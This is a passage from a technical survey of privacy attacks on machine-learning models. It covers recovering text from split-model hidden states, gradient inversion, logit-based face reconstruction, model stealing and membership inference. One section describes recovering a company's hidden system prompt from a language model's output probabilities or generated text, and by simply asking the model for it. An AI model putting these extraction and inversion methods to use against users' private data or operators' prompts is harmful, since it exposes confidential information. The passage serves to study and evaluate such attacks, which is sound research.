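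*What Does the Server See?* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) proposes a simpler attack called ActInv, which applies output matching to text. The attacker is an honest-but-curious server that knows all the weights. It adjusts a whole sequence of embeddings until the device's layers turn them into the observed hidden states, then replaces each embedding with the nearest token's. With five blocks of layers on the device, ActInv recovered between 92.1% and 99.9% of the tokens across ten models from the Qwen3 and Falcon families. The prompts averaged 36 tokens in a general collection and 112 in a collection of patient-doctor conversations.

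Fan and colleagues report that ActInv matches SipIt's accuracy in a sixth of the time, at 0.78 minutes per prompt against 4.92. For this comparison, they shortened the prompts to a tenth of their length, about four tokens on average. SipIt's disadvantage should grow with longer prompts, because it works through them one token at a time. Running more of the model's blocks on the device reduced the leak only gradually. Even with seven blocks on the device and half of each hidden state set to zero, the server recovered 70% of the tokens in general prompts and 76% in medical ones.

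SipIt and ActInv both need the weights, because the attacker has to compute the hidden states that a guess would produce. The theorem guarantees that the prompt and the state match one to one, but it gives an observer without the weights no way to find the match. Such an observer would need pairs of prompts and states to train an inverse model, or similar text to build a substitute for the device's layers. In Fan and colleagues' tests, an attack that trains a separate model to read tokens from hidden states scored 43%, compared with over 99% for ActInv. The gap gives a rough idea of how much the weights help, although a better inverse model might score much higher. SipIt also needs the state at every position. Nikolaou and colleagues leave open how to recover a prompt efficiently from the last state alone, even with the weights.

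### Codes and gradients in split fine-tuning

Keeping the weights secret is difficult when clients fine-tune a model that the server already has. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning*, consider the U-shaped arrangement, where the client keeps the first and last layers. The server can run the hidden states it computes through its own copy of the last layers to predict the next token at each position, and accurate predictions reveal the text. The client can withhold its updated layers, but fine-tuning changes them so little that the server's original copy still works.

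This observation comes from *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Private Fine-Tuning in Split-Based Frameworks* (2024), which introduced an attack called BiSR. BiSR uses the data exchanged between client and server in both the forward and backward passes of training. One part uses the attacker's knowledge of the pretrained weights to turn the hidden states back into text. A second refines the result by gradient matching, using gradients from the backward pass. A third adapts the attack to noise of unknown strength in the hidden states.

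The combination performed significantly better than the hidden states alone when the private text came from a different dataset than the attacker's own, and when the client added noise to the hidden states. In both cases, the attacker has trouble recovering the text from the states directly, so the gradient can help. ActInv's results suggest that when the states are clean and the weights are known, a gradient can often add little.

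### Recovering a prompt from predictions

A language model's prediction is much larger than an image classifier's. Llama 2 returns a probability for each of 32,000 tokens, whereas a 64-token prompt contains at most about 960 bits. *Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) showed that these probabilities contain some information about the whole prompt. The researchers replaced one word near the start of a Wikipedia passage with a synonym and compared the predictions at later points. The most likely next tokens soon stopped changing noticeably, but small differences remained in the probabilities of the thousands of unlikely ones.

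"Language Model Inversion" studies an attacker who wants to recover a hidden prompt, such as the instructions that a company puts before every user's message. The attacker doesn't have the model's weights but can run it on other prompts. The attacker collects the model's next-token probabilities for 2.3 million known prompts of up to 64 tokens, then trains a second language model to turn the probabilities back into text. Using the probabilities for a single next token, this method recovered 26.6% of unseen prompts exactly for Llama 2 7B and 23.4% for its chat version. On conversational prompts from a different source, it recovered between 6% and 7% exactly for both models.

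Asking a model for its prompt was sometimes an easier way to recover it. Morris and colleagues wrote or collected 20 such requests, and the best one recovered 36.5% of the prompts exactly from the base model. None of them recovered any prompt exactly from the chat version, which had instructions not to reveal its prompt.

Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, improved the attack by using the predictions for several generated tokens. They first had to make each prediction smaller. The model computes its logits by multiplying the last hidden state $h$ by a matrix with one row $w_i$ per token, so

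$$\log\frac{p_i}{p_V}=(w_i-w_V)\cdot h$$

where $V$ is the last token in the vocabulary. In Llama 2 7B, $h$ has 4,096 numbers. About that many log-ratios therefore determine $h$ up to a fixed linear transformation, and the other 28,000 probabilities add nothing.

Someone who sees the full probabilities has, in effect, the model's last hidden state. By the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues, a single exact prediction would then almost certainly identify the prompt. In practice, a trained inverter recovered 24.3% of prompts for Llama 2 Chat from one prediction, 40.5% from 16, and 51.1% from 64. If the first prediction already identifies the prompt, later ones can't add information in Shannon's sense, but they make the existing information easier to use. Nazir and colleagues suggest that some parts of a prompt visibly affect the predictions only later in the answer.

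Results depend heavily on the model and the kind of prompt. For Llama 2 Chat, the attacker recovered 60.5% of a set of programming prompts but only 13.0% of conversational ones. With 32 predictions, the attacker recovered 32.6% of the general prompts from Llama 3 Instruct, compared with 45.4% from Llama 2 Chat. Nazir and colleagues think Llama 3's more thorough post-training may explain the difference.

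Most users see only the generated text. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) describes two attackers with only this access. One runs the last stage of a model spread over several computers and sees a single answer to somebody else's prompt. The other is a user who wants the system prompt and can collect as many answers as they like. Text carries less information than probabilities. For example, the answer "Bogotá" suggests a question about Colombia's capital but doesn't reveal its wording.

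Morris and colleagues trained an inverter on generated text. It got many of the words right but recovered no prompts exactly. This failure was due to the method, since a later text-only attack by Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov recovered 21.1% of the prompts for Llama 2 Chat in Nazir and colleagues' tests. That was nearly as many as an attacker recovered from the full set of probabilities for the first word of the answer. For the base model, the text-only attack recovered 41.0%, compared with 27.0% from the first-word probabilities, so several words of an answer can be more useful than a complete prediction for the first word. An attacker who saw the probabilities at every step did better than both. On conversational prompts to the chat model, the text-only attack recovered only 1.2%.

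### Recovery by channel

Researchers measure success differently for each channel, so the table's last column shows what each figure counts. Only the figures for whole sentences or prompts measure the same kind of result, but they come from different models and texts.

| Channel | What the attacker needs | Text | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| One client's gradient (*DAGER*) | Weights | 128 film-review sentences, Llama 2 7B | 99.7 (ROUGE-2) |
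| One client's gradient (Kalikman and colleagues) | Weights, batch size, sequence lengths | 8 sequences of 16 tokens, Gemma-3-4B | 92.2 (ROUGE-1) |
| Average gradient of the other clients (Shrikanth and colleagues) | Weights, own gradient | 128 film-review sentences of up to 16 tokens, Pythia-160M | 78.1% of sentences exactly |
| Hidden states at every position (Nikolaou and colleagues) | Weights | 20 tokens, GPT-2 | 100% of prompts exactly |
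| Hidden states at every position (Fan and colleagues) | Weights | 36 or 112 tokens on average, ten models | 92.1–99.9% of tokens |
| Probabilities for one token (Morris and colleagues) | Predictions for known prompts | Up to 64 tokens, Llama 2 Chat | 23.4% of prompts exactly |
| Probabilities for 64 tokens (Nazir and colleagues) | Predictions for known prompts | General instructions, Llama 2 Chat | 51.1% of prompts exactly |
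| Generated text only (tested by Nazir and colleagues) | Answers to known prompts | General instructions, Llama 2 Chat | 21.1% of prompts exactly |

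## Direct comparisons of the channels

Separate experiments can't show whether gradients or predictions reveal more, because they use different models, data and measures. A few studies have tested two channels on the same task, but the attackers usually differ in more than the channel they observe, and one often starts with much better auxiliary data.

### Gradients against logits

Takahashi and colleagues made the comparison most relevant to federated learning. They attacked FedMD, in which clients send the server only their logits for public images, and then attacked FedAvg on the same three collections of faces. In each collection, the private data were ordinary photographs of 200 people. The public data contained ordinary photographs of other people and less revealing photographs of the 200 targets, which showed them wearing masks in LFW, at a younger age in LAG, and blurred in FaceScrub.

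Paired-logits inversion, an attack on FedMD, exploits a gap in confidence between the server's model and a client's. The server trains its model on the public data, which shows an LFW target only in masked photographs. The client that holds the target's private photographs also trains its model on the uncovered face. Given that face, the client's model would be confident and the server's would not.

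The server has no private photographs with which to observe this gap, so it starts with public photographs of other people. For each photograph $x_i$, it has its own model's prediction $p_i^S$ and the client's prediction $p_i^C$. It trains an inverter $G$ to turn the pair back into the photograph:

$$\min_G\ \sum_i\lVert G(p_i^S,p_i^C)-x_i\rVert$$

To reconstruct person $j$, the server then needs the pair of predictions that a private photograph of $j$ would produce. It estimates them by maximising

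$$p_j^C+p_j^S+\alpha H(p^S)$$

where the entropy $H$ is largest when the server's model is completely undecided. The best client prediction is 100% for person $j$. With 1,000 people and the published setting of $\alpha=5$, the best server prediction is 0.12% for person $j$ and 0.10% for everyone else, which is hardly better than a guess. The inverter turns this pair into a face. The server repeats the process for every client and keeps the image that is least noisy and least like the others, since clients without photographs of that person tend to yield similar images.

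For FedAvg, Takahashi and colleagues adapted the cosine version of gradient matching to look for one typical image of each person, so both attacks aimed at class reconstruction. A reconstruction counted as a success if it was closer, by SSIM, to the average private photograph of the target than to the average photograph of anyone else. The table shows the success rates with ten clients.

| Attack | FaceScrub | LAG | LFW |
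|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching on FedAvg | 95.0% | 98.5% | 85.5% |
| Paired logits on FedMD, no image prior | 70.0% | 65.5% | 76.5% |
| Client's logits only, no image prior | 55.5% | 57.0% | 71.5% |
| Paired logits on FedMD, strong image prior | 65.5% | 2.0% | 100% |

Without an image prior, the gradient attack did better than the logit attack by 25, 33 and 9 percentage points. The logit attack still identified about two thirds or more of the people in FedMD, a protocol that many researchers had recommended as a defence against gradient attacks. Yang and colleagues' 2019 decoder succeeded for at most 10% of people in FedMD, so a developer who tested only that attack would have thought the protocol nearly safe.

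The two attackers worked under different conditions. The gradient attacker used no public images but had to know how many people each client's data covered. The FedAvg clients trained for three rounds and the FedMD clients for five, partly on public data, so the attackers saw messages from differently trained models. The experiment therefore compares two protocols, which is useful to someone choosing between them, but it doesn't isolate the effect of sending a gradient instead of logits. The mutual-information proposition in the same paper doesn't establish that effect either, because it concerns predictions for private records.

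Attack success can also differ greatly between protocols that share the same kind of message. Takahashi and colleagues attacked two other logit-sharing protocols without using an image prior. In DS-FL, whose public images have no labels, they succeeded for 48.5% of people on FaceScrub, 15.0% on LAG and 17.5% on LFW. In FedGEMS, where the server trains a larger model, they succeeded for 16.5%, 39.0% and 64.5%. On every dataset, the highest and lowest success rates among the logit-sharing protocols were at least 50 percentage points apart, a larger gap than the one between FedMD and FedAvg.

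The success rate depends more on how distinctive the reconstructed faces are than on image quality. Before training the inverter, the server softens the predictions with a temperature. Lowering this from 3 to 0.3 on LFW raised the average SSIM from 0.476 to 0.745 but cut the success rate from 79% to 4.5%. The images looked more like the private photographs overall, but nearly all matched someone else at least as well as the target.

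### A prior that already shows the target

To achieve the 100% success rate on LFW, the server used an image generator to remove the mask from the target's public photographs, then heavily penalised reconstructions that differed from the unmasked images. The attacker thus started with a fairly good picture of the person it was trying to reconstruct. This makes the success rate weaker evidence that logits can reveal more than gradients.

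The prior images had an SSIM of 0.923 with the private photographs, compared with only 0.769 for the final reconstructions. The server would probably have done at least as well by ignoring the client's logits and submitting the unmasked photographs. On LAG, where the generator had to predict how a young face would age, the prior's SSIM was 0.483. Giving this prior the same large weight cut the success rate from 65.5% to 2%.

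Neither figure measures how much the logits reveal. Measuring that would require a third attacker who has the prior but receives no message, as in the test Yin and colleagues ran with DeepInversion. A fair comparison would also give the prior to the gradient attacker, who could use it much as GIAS uses an image generator.

Without the image prior, the logit attacker still has some auxiliary data. The inverter learns what faces look like from hundreds of other people, and the server's model trains on masked photographs of the targets. The gradient attacker has only a penalty on speckled images. The comparison favours the logit attacker in this respect, but the gradient attack still won on all three datasets.

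### Stealing a model through its logits

Paired-logits inversion needs public images related to the private ones. *Quantifying and Defending against the Privacy Risk in Logit-based Federated Learning* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that works with unrelated public images. An honest-but-curious server tries to copy a client's model by training its own model to give the same logits on the public images. The server doesn't need to know the public images' labels or the client's architecture.

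The server improves its copy by using logits from several rounds. In round $T$, it trains the copy to match

$$\hat p^{\,T}=\sum_{t=T-T_0}^{T}\frac{t}{Z}\,p^{\,t}$$

where $p^{\,t}$ are the client's logits in round $t$ and $Z$ makes the weights add up to one. With $T_0=3$ in round 30, the last four rounds get weights of between 24% and 26%, so this is nearly a plain average. It raised the copy's accuracy by a little over two points compared with using only the current round. Including one more round didn't help, which Wan and colleagues attribute to the poorer quality of early predictions.

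In the experiments, ten clients trained on photographs of house numbers.

| Public images | Client's accuracy | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 71.1% | 71.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 53.6% | 53.8% |
| TinyImageNet | 51.1% | 53.5% |

Unrelated public images made both the copy and the client's own model less accurate. Choosing such images therefore made the protocol less useful without stopping the server from matching the client's accuracy. Wan and colleagues also prove a bound on how far a model's error on the public images can differ from its error on the private ones. The bound is loosest when the images are unrelated, so the experiments are better evidence for that case. But the experiments measure accuracy, and two models that are each 54% accurate may classify different images correctly.

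A server with a good copy of the model can compute input gradients and run white-box attacks on the copy, as LOKT does with its surrogate models. Wan and colleagues suggest that a stolen model could also enable gradient-based attacks on private training data. Gradient matching would still require a parameter gradient from the client, and the client never sends one in this protocol. Wan and colleagues' attack gives the server approximate weights, and they didn't compare it with an attack on gradients.

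### Membership inference from outputs and gradients

Membership inference allows a closer comparison, because an attacker can test the same record on the same model using either outputs or gradients. In *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018) gave their attacker a trained model and a record that may have been in its training set. The attacker trained a classifier to recognise members, using part of the real training data as examples. For CIFAR-100, the attacker had 25,000 of the 50,000 training images, which is a generous assumption. The table shows the classifier's accuracy, where guessing would score 50%.

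| Data and model | Prediction | Outputs of the layers | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | 74.2% | 74.6% | 75.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 62.2% | 62.2% | 64.3% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 67.7% | 67.7% | 74.3% |
| Hospital records (Texas-100) | 63.0% | 63.3% | 68.3% |
| Shopping records (Purchase-100) | 67.6% | 67.6% | 73.4% |

Attacks using gradients outperformed those using predictions by 0.9 to 6.6 points. Training reduces the loss on the training records, so their gradients tend to be smaller than those of new records. The advantage of using gradients was largest for DenseNet, which had 25.6 million weights, compared with 1.7 million for ResNet.

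The attacker computed these gradients itself from the record and the weights, both of which it already had. The experiment therefore tests whether weights reveal more than predictions, which is the question the theorem of Sablayrolles and colleagues addresses. It doesn't refute the theorem, because the theorem concerns the best possible attack and this attacker judged each record using only the target model.

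The AlexNet results also suggest that gradients can help without adding information. The last layer's gradient alone gave 75.1%, and adding the gradients of earlier layers raised this by less than 0.1 points. For the usual classification loss, an attacker who knows the true label and the outputs of the last two layers can calculate the last layer's gradient, so any advantage it has over those outputs must come from presenting the same information in a form that the classifier can use more easily.

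Nasr and colleagues also attacked federated training in which four participants actually exchanged messages with a server. With AlexNet, a passive server that saw each participant's weights separately inferred membership with 85.1% accuracy. A passive participant, who saw only the shared average, reached 73.1%. The server also did better in the other three tests, by 4 to 7 percentage points. The participant's accuracy was lower when there were more participants, falling from 89% with one other participant to 67% with four others.

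Membership was easier to infer late in training. The server inferred it correctly 57.4% of the time when it observed five rounds from the first 25, and 85.1% of the time when it observed five rounds from the 100th to the 300th. Gradient matching usually becomes harder as training proceeds, so the riskiest time to share an update depends on what the attacker wants to know.

### Hiding part of the model

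In *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes*, Mazzone, Everts and colleagues (2024) studied attackers who can see only some of a model's layers. They used the attack of Nasr and colleagues on one layer at a time, keeping the rest of the setting the same. The attacker could use both the output and the gradient of the exposed layer.

The last layer revealed far more about membership than the second-to-last. On Purchase-100, the attack was right 90.1% of the time with the last layer and 55.1% with the second-to-last. On handwritten digits, the figures were 64.5% and 50.8%. Mazzone and colleagues call the drop on handwritten digits a 17.8-fold reduction, measuring how far each figure exceeds 50%. They kept some of the training sets small to make the models vulnerable, so the absolute figures may be higher than usual. Still, publishing predictions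 while hiding the inner layers would expose the layer that reveals the most about membership.

Mazzone and colleagues recommend hiding the first layer to defend against reconstruction. The attacks they consider, including the 2015 face attack and Deep Leakage from Gradients, need the derivative of the loss with respect to the input, which can't be computed without the first layer's weights. They considered this argument sufficient and ran no reconstruction experiment with the layer hidden, though they acknowledged that other attacks might get around this defense.

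FORA and SDAR work without access to the first layers, but they need the codes that those layers produce. If the second layer is fully connected and has a bias, dividing its weight gradients by its bias gradients for a single record reveals this code, so the attacker can try to build a substitute for the missing first layer.

Attacks that infer a trait of the private data showed no stable pattern. Mazzone and colleagues trained a network to recognise gender and used its gradients to infer whether a batch showed Black people. The attack using gradients from the first fully connected layer was right 53% of the time in one training run and almost 100% in another, with nothing else changed. A comparison of two layers or two channels on one trained model could therefore easily produce the wrong ranking.

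Li and colleagues found that an attacker with only 100 similar records inferred a shared trait from gradients on the Adult census data with an AUC of 0.92. Combining gradients from several rounds made attackers more accurate. They didn't test an attacker who had predictions for the same batches, so these results don't show whether predictions would have revealed the trait as well.

### Adding an explanation to a prediction

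An attacker who has the model's weights still can't compute the input gradient for a photograph they have never seen. They can get that gradient if an operator releases it to explain a prediction, for example as a heat map of the pixels that most affected the result.

The one-unit model shows how different this message is from a parameter gradient. For the record $(2,3)$, the derivative of the prediction with respect to the input is

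$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x}=p(1-p)\,w=(0.197,-0.197)$$

The records $(0,1)$ and $(500,501)$ give the same input gradient, so it reveals nothing about the record beyond the prediction. The parameter gradient identifies the record exactly. Dividing the input gradient by $p(1-p)$ gives the model's weights, $w=(1,-1)$. In a ReLU network, the input gradient also depends on which units the image activates, so it can reveal more about the image.

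Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploiting Explanations for Model Inversion Attacks*, tested how much explanations help an attacker reconstruct photographs. One of their target models predicted probabilities for six emotions from an image of a face. The attacker had the prediction and explanation for somebody's photograph, perhaps from a data breach, and could query the model with other images. The attacker tried to recover that photograph, which didn't have to be in the training set.

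Reconstructions from the six probabilities alone were poor and looked similar for different people. They were much better when the attacker also had an input gradient or another kind of heat map. A map with one value for each pixel of a $128\times128$ photograph adds 16,384 numbers, arranged in the same layout as the face. An inverter that preserved this layout worked better than one that treated the map as a plain list. Maps explaining several possible emotions improved the reconstructions further.

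The target model, private photographs and auxiliary data were the same with and without explanations, but the inverter needed extra layers to process the maps, which may account for some of the improvement. Zhao and colleagues also tested an attacker who received no explanation, but trained a substitute model, learned to guess its heat map from the real model's prediction, and used the guess to reconstruct the face. These reconstructions were better than those from ordinary inversion of the prediction, and close to those made with a real explanation. A heat map guessed from a prediction can't contain more information about the photograph than the prediction does, so this gain came from a better method.

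Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 25 attacks that use explanations, set out the comparison that would isolate an explanation's contribution:

$$\Delta=M(A\mid o,e,K,Q)-M(A\mid o,K,Q)$$

Here $M$ is the success of attack $A$, $o$ is the prediction, $e$ the explanation, $K$ the attacker's other knowledge and $Q$ the number of queries. Only $e$ should change, but many studies also change the query strategy or the attack model, so an improvement doesn't show how much the explanation itself leaked. The same formula would work with a parameter gradient as $e$.

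Oksuz and colleagues also describe a test in which Duddu and Boutet inferred traits such as race and sex. Explanations alone worked better than predictions alone, but giving the attacker both sometimes made the attack worse. An attacker can always ignore one of the two messages, so any such loss must come from the attack method. BiSR, by contrast, gained from combining two messages.

Input gradients are especially useful for copying a model, as the one-unit example suggests. In an experiment by Milli and colleagues that the review cites, a copy of a digit classifier reached 95% accuracy with 10 input-gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries that returned labels. The attacker chose the inputs and learned about the model, so the result is not evidence that input gradients are a hundred times better at revealing somebody else's data.

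### Ten attacks on the same models

*SoK* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares ten reconstruction attacks on the same models, using the same measures. The table shows results for five of these attacks on a VGG16 network trained on 1,000 or 20,000 CelebA faces. FID is the distance between two collections of images in a neural network's feature space, and lower is better.

| Attack | What the attacker has | PSNR, 1,000 / 20,000 | FID, 1,000 / 20,000 |
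|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Leakage from Gradients | Weights and a gradient | 11.0 / 11.2 dB | 377 / 383 |
| Updates-Leak | Predictions before and after an update, similar data | 13.2 / 12.5 dB | 192 / 260 |
| 2019 decoder | Predictions, similar data | 11.3 / 14.3 dB | 344 / 358 |
| DeepInversion | Weights | 9.7 / 11.3 dB | 287 / 235 |
| PLG-MI | Weights, similar data | 9.4 / 11.5 dB | 128 / 85 |

Deep Leakage, the only one of the five attacks that used a parameter gradient, had the worst FID. Its SSIM was 0.03 to 0.04, while Updates-Leak, which uses only predictions, reached about 0.2. These results are very weak evidence about gradients in general. Deep Leakage is the original 2019 search, which Geiping and colleagues had already found to fail on deeper, trained networks. It also had no auxiliary data, while Updates-Leak could learn from images drawn from the same collection as the private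 ones. The benchmark doesn't include the later gradient attacks that use generators or trained inverters.

The attacks also differ in whether they try to recover the records behind one update, as Deep Leakage and Updates-Leak do, or the training set as a whole. To score them all the same way, Wen and colleagues compared each reconstruction with the most similar private image. A larger set of private images makes a close match more likely, even if the reconstructions stay the same. This may partly explain why PLG-MI's PSNR rose by two decibels when the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 faces.

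That trend reversed when GPT-4o judged similarity. Wen and colleagues showed it a private photograph and six PLG-MI reconstructions, each from a model trained on a different number of faces, and asked which reconstruction was most similar to the photograph. It chose the one from the smallest training set 28% of the time and the one from the largest 8%. The model with the smallest training set had also memorised its images most. The measures also rank attacks differently. PLG-MI had by far the best FID, but the 2019 decoder beat it on PSNR at both sizes.

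Wen and colleagues changed one thing at a time in some of the benchmark's other experiments. They tested the value of the weights by running white-box attacks on the real model and on a copy made through black-box queries. Several of the stronger attacks did better on the real model, particularly on harder datasets. Replacing CelebA with FFHQ as the source of auxiliary faces made the generator-based attacks only moderately worse, so they did more than reproduce familiar faces. The 2019 decoder's FID improved from 358 to 330 when its auxiliary images came from CIFAR-100, which was less relevant, instead of the same collection as the private data, so the decoder was probably making poor use of what it received.

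Wen and colleagues also added a black square to the corner of some private training images to see which attacks would recover it. The model was sure to memorise the square. DeepInversion and GMI both reproduced it. DeepInversion had no auxiliary images, so the square must have come from the model. The 2019 decoder never reproduced the square, even when its auxiliary images included it.

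## Gradient attacks under realistic training conditions

Most of the image attacks described so far used small or untrained networks and a gradient from a single training step, and some gave the attacker extra information about the private batch. Several groups have tested attacks without these advantages and found that gradient matching usually fails on modern image classifiers, even for a single photograph. Other attacks still work on networks that begin with a fully connected layer. Taking several local steps before sending an update protects small networks much less than early tests suggested.

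### Batch statistics and labels

Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, questioned two assumptions behind the cosine attack of Geiping and colleagues. The attack's code gave the attacker the exact mean and variance that each batch-normalisation layer had computed from the private images, along with every image's label. Clients in federated training don't need to send these statistics or the labels.

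An attacker without the batch's statistics can instead use the averages that the network accumulates over training. Normalising the candidate images with these averages gave poor reconstructions. Normalising the candidates with their own statistics, and penalising statistics far from the averages, worked better. The table gives LPIPS for CIFAR-10 images and a ResNet-18, where a lower score means a reconstruction closer to the original. The attacker knew the labels in every case.

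| Batch size | Average, statistics known | Average, unknown | Best image, statistics known | Best image, unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 32 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.29 |

The averages changed little, and the first entry is 0.45 instead of 0.41 elsewhere in the same paper, which would halve the difference. The best reconstructions degraded more. The attacker could no longer obtain a recognisable reconstruction of a full-size ImageNet photograph.

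Huang and colleagues also showed reconstructions for unknown labels, but didn't score them. Their attacker had to search for the labels and the images together, and the reconstructions of a batch of 16 were visibly worse than with known labels. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so any batch of 16 repeats at least one label, and the simple rules for reading labels from a gradient don't reveal how often each one occurs. Searching for both together was a worst case for the attacker, who could have recovered some of the labels first.

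Hiding the batch statistics works only if clients also keep their running averages private. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) pointed out that a client's new average is normally 90% of the old average, which the server sent, plus 10% of the batch's value. If the server sent 0.50 and the client returns 0.53, the batch's value was $10\times0.53-9\times0.50=0.80$. The calculation is exact if the client takes one local step.

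### A probe for gradient matching

A failed attack may mean that the gradient lacks the necessary information, or only that the search failed to find the image. Valadi and colleagues designed a test that takes little compute, the target-interpolation feasibility probe, to help distinguish the two. It requires the private image, so auditors can use it but attackers can't.

The probe follows a straight path from random noise $x_0$ to the private image $x^*$:

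$$x(\alpha)=(1-\alpha)x_0+\alpha x^*$$

At points along the path, the auditor measures how much the mismatch between the gradients falls after a short step towards the image, then tries ten random steps of the same length from the same point. If the step towards the image lowers the mismatch by 0.02 and one of the random steps lowers it by 0.03, the search can reduce the mismatch more by moving in a direction other than towards the image. The score $\nu$ is the share of points where at least one random step lowers the mismatch more than the step towards the image, over the first 90% of the path and ten different noise images.

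A score of 0 means that no random step did better than the step towards the image. If the step towards the image were no better than a random one, it would be the best of the eleven about once in eleven tries, and $\nu$ would be about 0.91. The test takes about 4,000 passes through the network, while a single attack takes about 10,000 iterations, each of which requires more computation than a pass.

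The table compares the probe with full attacks on one image. The classifiers are adapted to CIFAR-10, and the last three networks detect objects in photographs.

| Network | $\nu$ | Full attack |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | 0.00 | Succeeds |
| SwinV2-T | 0.05 | Succeeds |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.01 | Fails |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.09 | Fails |
| MaxViT-T | 0.76 | Fails |
| YOLOv8-nano, normal training | 0.97 | Fails |
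| YOLOv8-nano, fixed batch statistics | 0.00 | Faint but visible structure |
| RetinaNet, batch statistics computed in training | 0.88 | Fails |
| RetinaNet, fixed batch statistics | 0.68 | Fails |
| DETR | 0.91 | Fails |

Batch normalisation explains the two YOLOv8-nano results. In normal training, each normalisation layer computes its mean and variance from the current image, so the gradient depends on the unknown image in a more complicated way. With fixed statistics, the layer only scales and shifts its input. Clients don't normally train YOLOv8 with fixed statistics, so the attack's success with them has little practical importance. The success was also easy to miss, since the mismatch varied by only about $10^{-10}$ along the path and the attack produced a uniform image until Valadi and colleagues switched to double precision.

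Every attack failed where $\nu$ was high, but a low $\nu$ didn't guarantee success. To find out why ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16 resisted attack, Valadi and colleagues started the search from the private image itself with varying amounts of noise added. The final reconstruction was only about as good as its starting point, which they take as evidence that many different images match the gradient about equally well.

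However, a difficult search would produce the same pattern. Chen and Liu's cosine search failed on a trained ResNet from a random start but succeeded from a better one, so the gradient had contained the information. Valadi and colleagues have shown that standard gradient matching fails on these networks, but this doesn't rule out that the gradients determine the image.

The probe also stops working on larger images. At $224\times224$ pixels, $\nu$ was 0 for every network, including those that resisted the attack, so the only evidence for full-size photographs comes from failed attacks.

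### Batch size, resolution, training and architecture

In *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, Guo, Wang and colleagues ran the cosine attack on 64 images from each of several datasets, mostly with a ResNet-18. The table compares their results with those of the other two audits.

| Condition | Huang and colleagues | Guo and colleagues | Valadi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger batch | LPIPS rises from 0.19 for one image to 0.45 for 16 | Worse | Swin-T fails with two ImageNet photographs |
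| Higher resolution | Single ImageNet photograph unrecognisable without batch statistics | Worse | SwinV2-T leaks small images but not ImageNet photographs |
| Trained network | Not compared | Worse | Not compared |
| Architecture | ResNet-18 for the main tests | Worse for deeper ResNets | Depends on normalisation and the first layers |
| Several local steps | Not tested | 10.5–15.2 dB | Not tested |

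Guo and colleagues derived a bound on the reconstruction error that grows with the square root of the number of pixel values in the batch. Increasing the image size from $32\times32$ to $224\times224$ pixels multiplies that square root by seven, as much as making the batch 49 times larger. But the proof assumes that the search has a single best solution. A batch of images has many, one for each ordering of the images, so the bound is at best a rough guide.

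In their experiments, recovering one image from a ResNet-50's gradients was less successful than recovering 64 images from a ResNet-18's. Training made the gradients of different images more alike, and so harder to distinguish during the search. Repeated labels had a similar effect. In a batch of four CIFAR-10 images, the attack scored 22.0 dB when all the labels differed, 20.0 dB when two images shared a label, 18.4 dB when three did and 14.0 dB when all four did.

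Valadi and colleagues found that small design choices could matter as much as depth. They attacked two versions of ResNet-18 with the same depth and width, using batches of 16 small images. The attack worked when normalisation and ReLU came before each convolution, and failed when they came after. At ImageNet size, only the reconstructions from Swin-T showed recognisable structure. Those from its successor SwinV2-T, which normalises later in each block, did not. The version of SwinV2-T adapted to small images did leak, so neither the position of the normalisation nor the resolution decides the outcome alone.

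These verdicts rest heavily on visual inspection. The ResNet-18 attack that counted as a success had an SSIM of 0.054, while the ImageNet attack on ConvNeXt-T scored 0.343 and counted as a failure. Valadi and colleagues acknowledge that SSIM poorly separates successful attacks from failed ones. They also tested only one image in each setting, and chose the ImageNet photograph because it leaked most from Swin-T, which may exaggerate the differences between networks. But they ran 30 attacks on each ImageNet network, told the attacker the label and tuned the settings each time, so bad luck is unlikely to explain the failures.

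Two reviews support the sceptical view. *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2024) concludes that gradient inversion poses a limited threat to practical systems. *SoK: Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks by what the attacker knows and is allowed to do. Valadi and colleagues report that this second review found that modern attacks still match gradients much as the 2019 attack did, and differ mainly in what they assume about the attacker. A newer attack may therefore score better because it assumes the attacker knows more.

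An attacker usually doesn't need to know the exact batch size. Bouros and Liavas found that moderately overestimating it generally preserved or improved the reconstructions from their subspace attack.

### Generators and exact methods

Guo and colleagues also tested attacks that use an image generator. One of them, GGL, searches for a latent code whose image produces the observed gradient. Its ImageNet reconstructions looked plausible whatever the batch size or training stage, but the gradient contributed little to this apparent success. When Guo and colleagues replaced the gradient with random noise, GGL still produced an image of the right kind of object because it had the label.

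CI-Net, which adjusts the generator's weights, came much closer to the actual pixels, but only when the attacked ResNet-18 used sigmoid activations. That limit may not hold for other architectures. Guo and colleagues used a similar method on vision transformers with LoRA updates. These models normally use a different activation function, and the method reconstructed small images fairly well but failed on large ones. Batch size, resolution and architecture affected the trained inverter of Wu and colleagues, but the training stage did not. The inverter needs suitable auxiliary images, which Guo and colleagues think a real server would rarely have.

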